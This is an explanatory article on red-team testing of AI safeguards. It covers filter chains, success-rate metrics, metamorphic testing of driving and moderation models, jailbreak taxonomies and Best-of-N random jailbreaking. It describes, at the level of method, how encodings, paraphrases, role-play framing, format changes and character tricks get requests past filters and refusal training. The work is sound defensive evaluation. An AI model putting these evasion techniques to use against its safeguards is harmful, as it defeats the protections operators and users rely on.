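# Finding vulnerabilities in machine learning models by varying prompts and filters

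## What is varied, and what counts as a vulnerability

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned to write by training on a very large body of text. Chatbots and many other products use one to answer their users. Developers train these models to decline certain requests, and usually add filters that screen what users send in and what the model sends back. Neither protection is complete. To find the gaps, a tester can systematically vary the prompt (the text, or sometimes the image, that goes in) and the filters. Varying the prompt shows which inputs make the system fail, and varying the filters shows which protections prevent those failures and how many harmless requests they block.

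"Prompt-variation and filter-variation testing" describes this work but is not the name of an established discipline. Its parts come from four sources. Software fuzzing feeds a program many altered inputs. Metamorphic testing checks how an output changes when the input changes in a known way. Ablation studies remove one component and repeat the test. Jailbreak benchmarks are standard collections of harmful requests for comparing attacks and defences. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give a reply its safeguards were meant to prevent.

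### The system as a chain

A request to a deployed chatbot passes through several components in a row. An input filter reads the prompt and may stop it. If the prompt gets through, the model receives it along with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the application's developer wrote. The model produces a reply, an output filter reads that reply, and the user sees either the reply or a stock refusal. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write the whole chain as a formula:

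Filter(LLM(Filter(P)))

P is the prompt, the inner filter checks the input and the outer filter checks the output. Each filter passes its text on unchanged if it finds nothing wrong, and otherwise returns nothing or a fixed message. Under this definition, an attack succeeds only if the prompt passes the input filter, the reply passes the output filter, and a judge (a person, a rule or another model) finds that the reply serves the harmful goal. This stricter definition matters in practice because earlier evaluations mostly attacked the model without its filters. When Xin and colleagues put filters back, nearly every attack technique they tried could be detected by at least one filter.

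The input filter can block a harmful request, the model can refuse it, or the output filter can block the reply. A tester who records only "no harmful reply" doesn't capture which of these happened. That information matters when someone proposes switching off one of the filters.

Here, a filter is any component outside the model's own training that screens or alters what enters or leaves the model. Some filters are crude, such as a keyword list. Others are guard models, which are trained to classify prompts or replies as allowed or not. Filters can also rewrite the prompt. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists two such methods: paraphrasing the user's input before the model receives it, and sending the model several randomly altered copies of a prompt and combining the answers. The second method departs from the formula's simple sequence because it calls the model several times for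 one request. Two of the seven safeguards tested in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) depart from it further. They read the model's internal activations while it processes the prompt, so they sit inside the chain's middle link. The order of filters also matters, because a filter that rewrites a prompt changes what every later component receives. The chain is still the right starting point, as long as its links aren't assumed to be independent. NIST warns that detection systems can themselves be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor.

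The word "filter" has a second common meaning that causes real confusion. In work on pictures, a filter is an effect such as blur or added contrast. An image filter of that kind protects nothing; a tester applies it to the input to see whether the model's answer changes, so it does the job of a paraphrase. (Engineers also use "filters" for the small feature detectors inside an image-recognition network, a third sense, which NIST's glossary records.)

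### One test case, two questions

Four choices define a test case. The seed request *s* is the unmodified input, such as a question that a bank's assistant ought to decline. The transformation *t* is a rule that turns the seed request into a variant, such as by paraphrasing it, translating it or changing its format. The filter configuration *c* sets which filters are on, in what order and at what thresholds. The repeat *r* is the attempt number, which is included because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a different reply the next time. The tester runs the case once, and the judge records the outcome *y*(*s*, *t*, *c*, *r*) as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

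Testing every combination of a hundred seed requests, ten transformations and four configurations, with five repeats of each, takes 20,000 calls to the system. As choices are added, the query budget (the number of calls that a test or an attacker is allowed) soon limits how many combinations can be tested.

Testers can vary the prompts while keeping the filters fixed to find where the system fails, then rerun the same prompts with different filters to see which filters prevent those failures. If both change at once, testers can't tell which change affected the result. The following table uses invented figures. The seed request asks a bank's assistant for another customer's balance, and each cell gives the number of failures in ten repeats.

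| Variant (invented data) | Input filter only | Input and output filters |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Translation | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Change of format | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The first column shows that the system handles a paraphrase but fails on a translation and on a change of format. The rows show that the output filter removes most of the failures from translation but none of those from the change of format. A team that tested only translations would have concluded that the output filter solved the problem. Testing only with both filters on might have led a team to dismiss translation as a minor problem, and it would have discovered the mistake when the output filter stopped working.

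Keeping prompts fixed while varying the filter means using the same text, word for word, and published comparisons do not always do this. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran 5,000 attacks against a multi-layer defence and recorded no leaks. Without its output filter, the same defence leaked 23 times in 5,000 attacks (about 0.5%), and the study scored those leaks as minor. This suggests that the filter prevents some leaks, but the two sets of attacks may not have been identical even though they were the same size. The 23 leaks measure the filter's contribution only to the extent that the prompts match.

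Sometimes the tester uses an adaptive attack, revising the prompts in response to each defence, as real attackers do. Only the seed requests then stay the same across configurations. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that such a test answers a different question from one with fixed prompts. It can show that two filters fail on the same harmful request, but not that they fail on the same input, because each may have let through a differently worded prompt that the other would have caught.

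Three rates summarise a grid of outcomes. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of seed requests, or of attempts, that end in a failure. The block rate is the share of inputs or replies that a filter stops, whatever the model would have done with them. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the system blocks or refuses, so it measures how often the safeguards obstruct ordinary users.

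The "or" in the first definition matters because counting by attempts and counting by seed requests can give different results. In the invented table, turning on the output filter lowers the ASR by attempts from 11 in 30 (37%) to 5 in 30 (17%). If the ASR is counted by seed requests, and one successful attempt is enough for a request to count, it is 100% in both columns, because the table has only one seed request and at least one attempt at it succeeds in each column.

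A high block rate may be a poor measure of safety. Xin and colleagues tried AutoDAN, an attack that generates prompts with a genetic search, on several models. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 54% of the attack prompts aimed at Llama 3.1 8B and 49% of those aimed at Mistral 7B. Without any filter, though, the attack drew harmful replies from Llama on 6% of the harmful requests and from Mistral on 98%, so most of the prompts the filter blocked for Llama would have failed anyway. To measure false refusals, they also paired each of their 417 harmful prompts with a harmless one on the same topic, which is a stricter test than small talk.

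### From a bad reply to a vulnerability

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which describes the Microsoft red team's work on more than 100 products, lists three things that are still unknown after the judge marks a reply as a failure: how likely the same prompt, or a similar one, is to produce a harmful reply again; why the model produced the reply; and whether the reply is harmful at all, since that depends on a detailed policy about which people disagree. The paper notes that traditional software vulnerabilities, by contrast, are usually reproducible and explainable.

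A model's reply to the same harmful request can change between runs. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests, with no jailbreak attached, to four small open models. Each model received each request twenty times, using five random seeds (numbers that start the random draws) at each of four temperatures (the setting that controls how random the choice of words is). A judge model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18 to 28% of the requests. Even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next word, the label changed between runs for 5 to 12% of them.

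Those figures count a change from refusal to a heavily hedged partial answer as much as a change to full compliance, and some of the movement at temperature 0 came from the judge labelling inconsistently. Instability was also concentrated in certain subjects. In the most detailed study of one model, 89% of copyright requests were unstable, but none of the fifteen on self-harm were. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to much larger ones. Despite these limits, a single test run can miss a weakness or turn up a failure that rarely happens again.

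A vulnerability is a failure that recurs, either across repeats of one prompt or across related inputs. If a system fails on one exact prompt nine times in ten, an attacker can rely on that prompt, but a developer might stop the attack by blocking that string. If the system fails occasionally on each of twenty paraphrases, blocking any one of them achieves almost nothing, and the weakness lies in how the system handles the request itself.

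This fits the vocabulary that people who handle reports of AI failures are trying to agree on. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation, and a vulnerability as a set of conditions that may lead to one. Safety engineers tend to call the latter a hazard. "Flaw" is the paper's broadest term and covers all of these, with or without malice and whether or not harm has occurred. The paper's definition of a vulnerability does not mention recurrence, but a bad reply is an event, and its recurrence is the evidence that lets a tester infer an underlying condition.

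There is no general threshold for how often a failure must recur to count as a vulnerability. OpenAI (2026), in the rules of a bounty programme that pays outsiders for reports, asks that certain attacks on its agents work at least 50% of the time. These attacks are prompt injections, in which the model follows instructions hidden in material it processes, such as a web page or an email, against its user's or operator's wishes. (NIST calls these indirect prompt injections and uses "prompt injection" more broadly.) The 50% threshold is sensible for sorting reports but would be a poor definition of safety, because an attacker who can retry freely with a prompt that works once in a hundred independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success in a hundred tries. When the potential harm is severe, even a low success rate counts as a finding.

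The definition of a failure also varies. The same OpenAI programme excludes jailbreaks, though the company runs private campaigns on particular harms such as biological risks. Longpre and colleagues compared twelve reporting systems and found wide differences in what each accepts; Google, for example, defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts three of them in its vulnerability programme. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found a similar split in AI vendors' disclosure policies. More than 80% of the policies that mentioned attacks such as data poisoning and model extraction treated them as eligible, while the treatment of harmful output and hallucination was patchy. A tester therefore has to write down what counts as a failure before the first run. Otherwise the judge's standard can drift between filter configurations, making the comparison invalid.

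### Red-teaming, and the nearest published procedure

Most organisations that look for such failures do it by red-teaming. In standard red-teaming, skilled people, often with tools, use their own judgement to try to make a system fail. They may drop a line of attack after two attempts, or spend a week on an odd reply that no planned grid of variations would have produced. Bullwinkel and colleagues use an open-source toolkit, PyRIT, that can generate variations of a seed prompt and score the replies, but they insist that people still choose the risks and design the attacks. Variation testing is more controlled than red-teaming because the tester changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed, rather than changing whatever looks promising.

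The closest thing to a published procedure for variation testing is *AI security testing*, from OWASP, a non-profit best known for its guidance on web security. *AI security testing* tells testers to collect a base set of attacks, tailor them to the system, and add variations such as synonyms, encodings and changed formatting. They should run the test several times, sending every input through the system's own interface so that the production filters apply, and check that harmless inputs still work. For systems that act on a user's behalf, the guide tells testers to report how often a result is reproduced instead of a single pass or fail.

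Variation is only one of nine steps in that procedure, and OWASP gives its results limited weight. According to OWASP, resistance to variations mainly shows that an attacker would need to make some effort, which deters only casual attackers because tools are so widely available. A low ASR therefore doesn't prove that a model is safe. This caution applies less when testers compare configurations to find which filter blocked the attacks, because that comparison needs a set of known, repeatable variants.

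## Testing classifiers and image models by changing their inputs

A bank's assistant should never disclose another customer's balance, so a tester can see at once whether it has failed. Correct behavior is harder to define for most machine learning systems. For example, nobody can say exactly how far a car should steer on a particular bend. Software testers call a source of right answers an oracle, and the lack of one is the oracle problem. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) faced this problem with self-driving cars in *DeepTest*, because fully specifying correct steering would amount to recreating the logic of a human driver. Hiring people to label more inputs doesn't always help. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) points out that even a security professional has trouble telling whether a program file is malicious without running it.

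Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by comparing two outputs instead of checking one. The tester runs the system on a seed input and on a transformed version of it, then checks whether the two outputs match or differ as expected. This expected relationship is called a metamorphic relation.

### Two worked examples

An image filter that subtracts the same amount from every pixel darkens a photograph of a left-bending road without moving the bend, so a driving model's steering angle should hardly change. A model that steers 4 degrees left on the original passes if it steers 3.5 degrees left on the dark copy. If it steers 9 degrees right on the dark copy, at least one of its two answers is wrong, and the tester can tell without knowing the correct angle. Pei and colleagues found a similar case, in which a model based on Nvidia's DAVE-2 driving system correctly turned left on one road image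 but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

The tester still has to decide how close is close enough. Demanding identical angles would flag harmless wobbles as errors, so Tian and colleagues set a tolerance:

(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ × MSE

Here θₜ is the angle the model gives for the transformed image, θ̂ is the human label for the original image, MSE is the model's mean squared error on unaltered images, and λ is a number the tester picks. One of the three models, Chauffeur, had an MSE of 0.06 on a scale where 1 stands for 25 degrees. With λ at 1, its angle can differ from the label by up to √0.06, or about 6 degrees, before the test counts an error. With λ at 4, the limit is about 12 degrees. A smaller λ causes more false alarms, and a larger one misses more real errors. The formula also allows larger deviations for a less accurate model, because the limit depends on the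 model's own MSE. The test still needs a human label for each original image, but not for the variants, which may be seventy times as numerous.

Text classifiers can be tested the same way. Suppose a program classifies restaurant reviews as positive or negative, and it labels "The soup was cold and the waiter ignored us" as negative. Replacing "soup" with "stew" should not change the label, and adding "We won't be back" should not make the program's score more favourable. The tester can check both without deciding what the exact score should be.

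However, if the program calls both the soup review and the stew review positive, it passes the first check even though both answers are wrong. A metamorphic test of this kind measures consistency, so it does not detect a mistake that the program makes both before and after the transformation.

### From disagreeing models to standard test sets

In DeepXplore, Pei and colleagues handled the oracle problem differently, by taking three models trained for the same job and looking for inputs on which they disagreed, since at least one of them must then be wrong. Their tool used each model's internal weights to work out which small changes to an input would make the models' answers diverge, made those changes, and repeated the process. It also favoured inputs that activated neurons (the model's individual computing units) that earlier tests had not activated. To keep the images plausible, the tool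 could only brighten or darken a whole picture, cover part of it with one small rectangle, or scatter tiny black patches like dirt on a lens.

The tests covered fifteen models for handwritten digits, photographs, driving, PDF files and Android apps. Starting from 2,000 seeds, the tool found between 1,720 and 1,930 inputs that caused disagreement for each driving model, and between 789 and 1,253 for each detector of malicious PDFs. Because the tool searched for such inputs deliberately, these counts don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use. Pei and colleagues warn that the count is a poor measure of test quality for images, since tiny changes to one picture can produce many failures with the same cause. Comparing the models' outputs also misses any mistake that all three make.

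In DeepTest, Tian and colleagues altered images to imitate changes that a driver might meet on the road, using nine transformations that included brightness, rotation, blur, fog and rain. They tested three models that had placed second, third and sixth in a self-driving competition run by Udacity, an online education company. In one experiment they applied seven transformations at ten settings each to 1,000 images, which made 70,000 variants. They report thousands of erroneous behaviours. The images that broke the steering relation had a mean squared error of 0.41, against 0.035 for their originals. An image breaks the relation when the model's steering angle is far from the human label, so these images were bound to have a large error and the gap is less impressive than it looks.

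Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, fixed the variants in advance instead of searching for failures. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies common corruptions such as noise and blur to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The oracle problem hardly arises, because each photograph already has a label and a little blur doesn't change what it shows. Results are comparable because everyone runs the same test. Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible change in relative robustness to corruption between AlexNet and the later ResNet classifiers, even though the ResNets were more accurate on clean photographs.

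A fixed list of corruptions can only expose weaknesses to the corruptions on it. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) notes that ImageNet-C includes three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur but no rotations, shifts or covered-up areas, so it proposes a broader benchmark. ImageNet-C also does not measure the worst case, because Hendrycks and Dietterich chose corruptions that happen by accident. A classifier that copes with random noise may still fail against noise that an attacker has designed for it.

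For language, the corresponding tool is CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) presented in *Beyond Accuracy*. It gives the tester a grid of linguistic capabilities and test types, and software that generates large numbers of examples to fill it. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes the three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the prediction, as with the soup and the stew. A directional expectation test makes a change that should shift the prediction in a particular direction, as with the added complaint.

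The published evidence for CheckList is mostly about the people using it. In one user study, practitioners who had the tool wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. In another, the team behind a commercial sentiment classifier found new bugs in a model it had already tested extensively. These results support the idea that the grid helps people think of tests, but they don't measure how often a typical language model fails one.

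### When the system under test is a filter

Researchers have since applied metamorphic testing to many kinds of AI software. Content moderation is the case closest to the filters around a chatbot. Moderation software reads posts on a social network and blocks abusive, pornographic or fraudulent ones, so it is a filter with no language model behind it. Failures are easy to score because the software either flags a message or lets it through, and the tester doesn't need a judge to interpret a free-text reply. The metamorphic relation is that if the filter flags a message, it should also flag an equally toxic variant.

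Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) based the transformations in *MTTM* on what people already do to get past moderation. They sampled 2,000 real messages in English and Chinese from four datasets. Three annotators judged 1,476 of the messages toxic, and judged that the writers had deliberately altered 121 of those. The team derived eleven relations from these 121 messages. Six change characters (swapping in look-alike letters, for example), four change words (such as replacing a word with one that sounds the same), and one changes the whole text by surrounding the toxic sentence with harmless ones. Sound-alike words accounted for 36.4% of the altered messages. Some of the other relations are based on very few examples. Only one message (0.8%) merged two characters into one.

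The team then tested moderation products from Google, Baidu and Huawei, and reported "error-finding rates" of up to 83.9% for Google, 51% for Baidu and 82.5% for Huawei. An error-finding rate is the number of toxic variants that a product wrongly lets through, divided by the number of variants generated. It is equivalent to an ASR counted by attempts in chatbot testing. Because the product being tested is itself the filter, the rate also equals 100% minus the block rate on those variants.

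Before making any variants, Wang and colleagues discarded every message that the product had failed to flag in its original form. Google's product had flagged only 168 of 537 pornographic messages, and Huawei's had flagged 598 of 1,515 abusive ones. The error-finding rate therefore measures how much protection the alteration removes, and excludes messages that got through unaltered. Baidu's spam filter, for example, flagged 280 of 1,000 unaltered spam messages, and abbreviating key words got 52.2% of those 280 past it (slightly above the 51% in the paper's abstract). If the messages it missed at first would also get through when abbreviated, the filter would stop about 134 of the 1,000.

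Each "up to" figure is one product's result on one transformation and one kind of content. Across the other transformations the rates fall as low as zero, and the pattern is more useful than the maximum. Inserting symbols into abusive words got 57.1% of variants past Google's product, 2.2% past Huawei's and none past Baidu's. Inserting ordinary letters instead got 72.7%, 56.2% and 12.1% past them, respectively. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Chinese products strip out unusual characters before classifying the text, and they cite a Baidu patent that describes such a step. This remains an inference because the products are closed, but it's a good example of how testing variants can reveal which protection is blocking them.

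The same group's next study, *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023), turned to text in images. Annotators examined 5,000 images from four social networks and found 240 that were toxic and deliberately altered. The resulting tool, OASIS, has 21 relations. It renders a toxic sentence as an image and then changes the lettering, the layout or the whole picture. Its error-finding rate reached 100% against products from Google, Microsoft, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent.

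Different transformations got past different products. Rotating a picture of abusive text by 45 degrees got every variant past Baidu's product but none past Google's. Drawing lines through the text got every variant past Tencent's product but none past Baidu's. A product that couldn't read text in pictures at all would miss every variant regardless of the transformation. As a small control, Wang and colleagues tested 150 ordinary toxic images from the internet, and the products detected 97.8% on average. Unaltered pictures of the same sentences would have been a better control, but the mildest transformations partly fill that role. Changing only the font got 2% of abusive variants past Google's product and 4% past Microsoft's.

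*Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to speech, with 14 relations that alter the sound (speed, pitch, echo) or the way a speaker pronounces the words. Its tool, MTAM, produced error-finding rates of 16.7% to 51.1% on five commercial products. According to the paper's results section, these rates are averages over all the relations, whereas the text and image figures are maxima, so they don't show that audio filters are more robust than text filters. Single audio relations also reached 100%. Some of the samples are small, such as the 33 seed clips behind Tencent's spam results.

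The products' responses suggest that most of them transcribe the speech and then classify the transcript. A failure may therefore come from the transcription even if the text classifier works well. A tester who sees only the final label can't tell which step failed, and each would need a different fix.

| | Text (MTTM) | Images (OASIS) | Audio (MTAM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 11 | 21 | 14 |
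| Commercial products tested | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Headline error-finding rate | 51% to 83.9% | 100% | 16.7% to 51.1% |
| What the headline is | Highest or near-highest result for each product | Highest result | Average for each product |
| Variants that people checked | 1,100 | 210 | 2,000 |
| Mean toxicity rating, out of 5 | 4.51 | 4.46 | 4.91 |

### Whether the variant keeps its meaning

These tests are valid only if the transformation leaves the correct answer unchanged. Otherwise, an apparent error is the tester's mistake. For example, rotating a road photograph by 30 degrees may well change the correct steering angle. Similarly, a filter is not wrong to let through a toxic word that is too garbled for anyone to read.

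Sometimes the tester can rule this out by limiting the allowed changes. The tool Pei and colleagues used to alter Android malware could add entries to the file that lists an app's features and permissions, but it couldn't remove entries or change the code, so the altered app still worked as malware.

Tian and colleagues had no such guarantee for driving, so they used a numerical rule to screen out suspect transformations. They reported errors only for transformations and settings at which the model's overall error stayed close to its error on the original images. This rule correctly removes large rotations, but it would also remove a real weakness if it affected enough of the images. For example, if a model steered badly in nearly every foggy picture, its overall error in fog would be high, and the rule would discard the fog results as unreliable.

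Text is harder still to check, because no formula establishes that two sentences mean the same thing. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Huang and colleagues, which found that 44% of the test cases from leading automatic generators were false alarms because their meaning had changed or their grammar was broken. The moderation studies therefore asked people to judge the altered inputs. In the text study, two annotators used a five-point scale to rate how toxic 100 variants from each relation were and how realistic the alterations were. They saw the sentences one at a time in shuffled order, so they couldn't use the original to decode a variant when judging its toxicity. The image study used twenty crowd workers and ten images per relation. The audio study had three annotators, who also rated how recognisable the speech was, giving it 4.29 on average.

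These are serious checks, and the averages are high, but a high average can include some very low scores. A mean toxicity of 4.51 could mean that every variant was nearly as toxic as its original, or that one variant in ten scored 1 and the rest averaged 4.9. The studies give a single mean over all relations, and the relations most likely to destroy meaning often have the highest error-finding rates.

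The text study's abbreviations are the clearest example of changes that may leave text hard for people to read. The English implementation replaces target words with their first letters, so a single toxic word may shrink to one initial, which is harder to understand than a familiar abbreviation like "ASAP". These abbreviations produced the headline figures for both Google and Huawei. In the image study, every commercial product missed at least 86% of the variants with mirrored text, but Wang and colleagues concede that people also find mirrored text hard to read and may need editing software to flip it back.

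Variants that lose their meaning have little effect on a finding that a filter is badly broken, but they can invalidate a finding that it is slightly broken. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 20 of 100 variants have lost their meaning, so the filter is right to pass them. If 84 of the 100 get past, excluding those 20 lowers the rate from 84% to 80% (64 of 80). If only 25 get past, it lowers the rate from 25% to about 6% (5 of 80). The broad result of the text study probably holds, because transformations that are easier to read did nearly as well as abbreviation. Sound-alike words, for instance, got 73.4% of abusive variants past Google's product and 77.4% past Huawei's. The exact ranking of transformations is much less certain.

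### Retraining on the failures

All three studies also fed failed variants back into a model as training examples. They did this only with research models, because the commercial products don't let outsiders retrain them.

In the text study, adding 300 failures to an abuse classifier's training data cut error-finding rates from 12–81.4%, depending on the relation, to 0–5.9%. Accuracy on ordinary messages fell only from 91.5% to 91.2%. In the image study, adding 1,000 failures cut the rates from 44–100% to 4–36%, and mirrored text was the hardest to fix. Most rates also fell steeply in the audio study, but the retrained model still missed 40% of insulting clips with boosted bass.

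Retraining helped, at least against these transformations. But each study tested the retrained model on the same kinds of alteration it had just trained on, so the results don't show how it would handle other kinds.

Retraining can also increase false positives, which two of the studies weren't designed to detect. They labelled every failed variant as toxic, so if some variants had lost their meaning, the model was learning to flag harmless text, such as a stray initial. Accuracy on ordinary, unaltered messages wouldn't show this. The audio study did test harmless altered clips, and the retrained model wrongly flagged 3.3% of them, averaged over the twelve kinds of alteration, up from 1.4% before retraining.

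## How prompt variants are generated and chosen

The moderation studies copied their transformations from messages that people had already disguised. Someone testing a chatbot can't work from a short list of transformations, because users can rewrite a request in endless ways without changing what they want. The tester has to sort the possible transformations by what they change, then decide which variants are worth sending to the system.

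### What each kind of transformation tests

Some transformations change only the spelling or surface form of a request, for example by swapping letters, adding spaces or accents, or substituting look-alike characters. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) explain that these edits break up the words a filter looks for or change how software divides the text into tokens (the fragments that a model processes), but the model can still reconstruct the request. A filter's failure to catch these edits suggests that it matches strings or that nothing cleans up the text first.

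Paraphrases, synonyms and euphemisms replace telltale phrases with ordinary ones, so cleaning up the text won't catch them. If a paraphrase succeeds where the seed request failed, the filter, or the model during refusal training, has probably learned to recognize particular phrases instead of the request's meaning.

Translating or encoding prompts tests whether the protections cover everything the model can read. A model may understand a request in Welsh or in a simple code even though its developers wrote most of their safety examples in plain English. A failure suggests that the model understands inputs that its safety training didn't cover or that the guard model in front of it can't understand.

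Framing surrounds the request with a story, a role for the model to play, a claimed purpose or a new set of rules. The request can stay unchanged, so a keyword filter should still find it. When a framed request gets through, either the model gives the frame more weight than its own restrictions, or a guard model has judged the message as a whole and the harmless text has made it seem less harmful.

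A tester can also keep the request the same and change only the output format, for example by asking for a table or computer code. If this produces an answer that was previously blocked, it suggests that the developers trained the model to refuse mostly when the request is for ordinary prose, or that the output filter works poorly on the new format.

Finally, testers can vary where the request appears in a conversation. They may make it in the tenth message instead of the first, or spread it over several messages that look harmless separately. A failure suggests that the filter reads each message alone, or that the model refuses less reliably as the conversation gets longer.

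These readings are all tentative. An encoded request may fail to produce a harmful reply only because the model couldn't decode it, in which case the failure isn't evidence about its safeguards. A good control is to encode a harmless request the same way. If the model answers that request sensibly, it can read the code, and its refusal of the harmful one is evidence about its safeguards. If it refuses both, it may be reacting to the encoding rather than the content.

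### Covering a taxonomy

One way to choose variants is to list every known class of transformation and test at least one variant from each. MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, has taken this approach furthest. It tested 39 systems with version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, and none scored better for jailbreak resistance than for safety on plain requests. But that version grouped attacks under loose descriptive labels, which made it hard to tell which kinds of manipulation a model resisted.

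Version 0.7, from February 2026, contained a classification and a method but no scores, and MLCommons states that it is not a benchmark release. The classification has four families, eight categories and seventeen "leaves", the narrowest classes.

| Family | Categories |
|---|---|
| Perturbation | Edits made by hand for one prompt; edits designed for reuse across many prompts |
| Encoding abuse | Unicode tricks; wrappers and schemas |
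| Overt carriers | Direct overrides; role-play and templates |
| Composition and ordering | Misleading context; assembly from fragments |

The principle is to classify attacks by how they manipulate the model rather than by the harm they aim at. Role-play attacks, for example, form one category whether the user wants a weapon or someone's home address. Testers can then see whether a weakness comes from the manipulation or from the subject of the request.

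A taxonomy also guards against a lopsided test set. Role-play jailbreaks get a lot of publicity, so informal collections tend to be full of them. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a collection contains 80 role-play variants and 20 encoded ones, and that half of each succeed. The developer then trains the model against role-play, and only 5% of those variants still work. The ASR by attempts falls from 50% to 14%, which looks like a large general improvement, but the encoded variants still succeed half the time. Reporting each class separately would have shown that only the role-play success rate fell.

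To build the tree, Maple and colleagues made a rough draft and searched the literature from 2015 to 2025. They included practitioners' online lists because several important techniques had appeared there before anyone published a paper on them. They then placed real attacks on the tree one at a time. When an attack fitted two places or none, they tightened a definition or split or merged branches. They stopped when a full pass over the collection required no changes. Each attack must go on exactly one leaf, according to its dominant mechanism, because otherwise two organisations could label the same prompt differently and get different success rates for the same class.

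The one-leaf rule has a cost. Some prompts mix several techniques with none clearly dominant, and the team sets these aside for a later version. Real attackers are free to combine techniques, so a tester may want to do the same, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. With *k* transformations to choose from, a tester who applies *m* different ones in a row has this many possible sequences:

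k × (k − 1) × … × (k − m + 1)

The order of transformations matters because translating a request will probably remove any misspellings added before it. The following table uses one transformation from each of the seventeen leaves and assumes 264 seed requests (the number in the current MLCommons benchmark) with five repeats of each test.

| Transformations in a row | Possible sequences | Calls to the system |
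|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 22,440 |
| 2 | 272 | 359,040 |
| 3 | 4,080 | 5,385,600 |

Some of these sequences make no sense, but even the ordered pairs exceed most query budgets. Testing each pair once on ten randomly chosen seed requests would take only 2,720 calls, which is enough for a first pass but could easily miss a pair that works on just a few kinds of request. The table's counts are also too low, since they assume one version of each transformation, and a single leaf such as paraphrase covers an unlimited number of texts.

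*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026) is the first version to run the whole procedure. The researchers tested eight open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, using 24 seed requests for each of eleven kinds of harm. They sent each request in its plain form, then in transformed versions, and judged both sets of replies by the same standard. The main result is the "resilience gap", the share of safe replies to plain requests minus the share of safe replies to transformed ones.

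Unsafe replies rose from 11.08% without attacks to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. Role-play and template attacks and wrapper and schema attacks had the highest average success rates. The gap varied widely between models, averaging about 21 points for the three with at most 31 billion parameters. If the overall figure is a plain average over the eight models, the gap for the five larger ones must average about zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it.

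Maple and colleagues suggest that a model may score as safer under attack for reasons other than better judgement about harm. The model may have failed to understand the transformed request. The judge, which tended to mark safe replies as unsafe, may have erred differently on replies to the original and transformed requests. Or the model may have learned to recognise the format of a jailbreak and refuse any request written that way, including harmless ones. Eight models are too few to determine which explanation is right, and the team treats the difference between small and large models as preliminary.

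The benchmark's coverage is also narrower than the taxonomy's. The team implemented twelve attacks but left one out of the results because the judge couldn't handle it. Since each attack belongs to one leaf, the reported scores cover at most eleven of the seventeen leaves. Version 0.7 excludes conversations of more than one turn because their outcome depends on earlier turns and on how the attacker adapts, which makes individual prompts hard to label. It also excludes attacks in several languages, even though its requirements list translation among the major families that a taxonomy should span. The benchmark therefore leaves two of the six kinds of change described above, language and position in a conversation, largely unmeasured.

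A taxonomy cannot cover a class of attack that nobody has described yet. MLCommons deliberately uses only known techniques. If a new attack doesn't fit anywhere in the taxonomy, the team looks for other attacks that rely on the same trick before adding a category. This keeps the taxonomy tidy but means it always lags behind attackers.

Faster implementation can shorten the lag. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a system in which AI agents turn published jailbreak papers into runnable attacks. They reproduced 30 attacks and ran all of them against ten models with one judge. The reproduced success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points above the published ones. That small average doesn't mean each reproduction was close, because an attack that came out ten points too high would cancel out one that came out ten points too low. Even so, testing all 30 attacks under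 the same conditions removes a common reason why published rates can't be compared.

Open-source tools automate much of the routine work. Garak, a scanner maintained by Nvidia, sends a library of known attacks to a model and runs detectors over the replies. PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit, can also chain transformations, run conversations in which one model attacks another, and store the results. These tools make broad coverage easy, but the tester still has to supply seed requests that suit the product and check that the detectors recognise its particular failures.

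### Sampling variants at random

A tester can also generate variants at random. The tester makes some small random changes to a seed request, sends the variant, and judges the reply, then starts again from the original seed until a variant succeeds or the query budget runs out. Because the attempts are independent, thousands can run at the same time.

In the best-known example, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues generated up to 10,000 variants of each harmful request by randomly changing features such as capitalisation and letter order. At least one variant succeeded for 89% of the requests on GPT-4o and for 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though the models may still have refused almost every individual variant. Both models are now old, but the result still matters because it showed that a patient attacker with no skill could get through the safeguards of leading models.

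Larsen found that even an unaltered request can draw different replies on different runs, so not every success in such a test comes from the transformation. The tester should send the unaltered seed request as many times as the variants. Only the difference between the two success rates shows what the random changes contributed.

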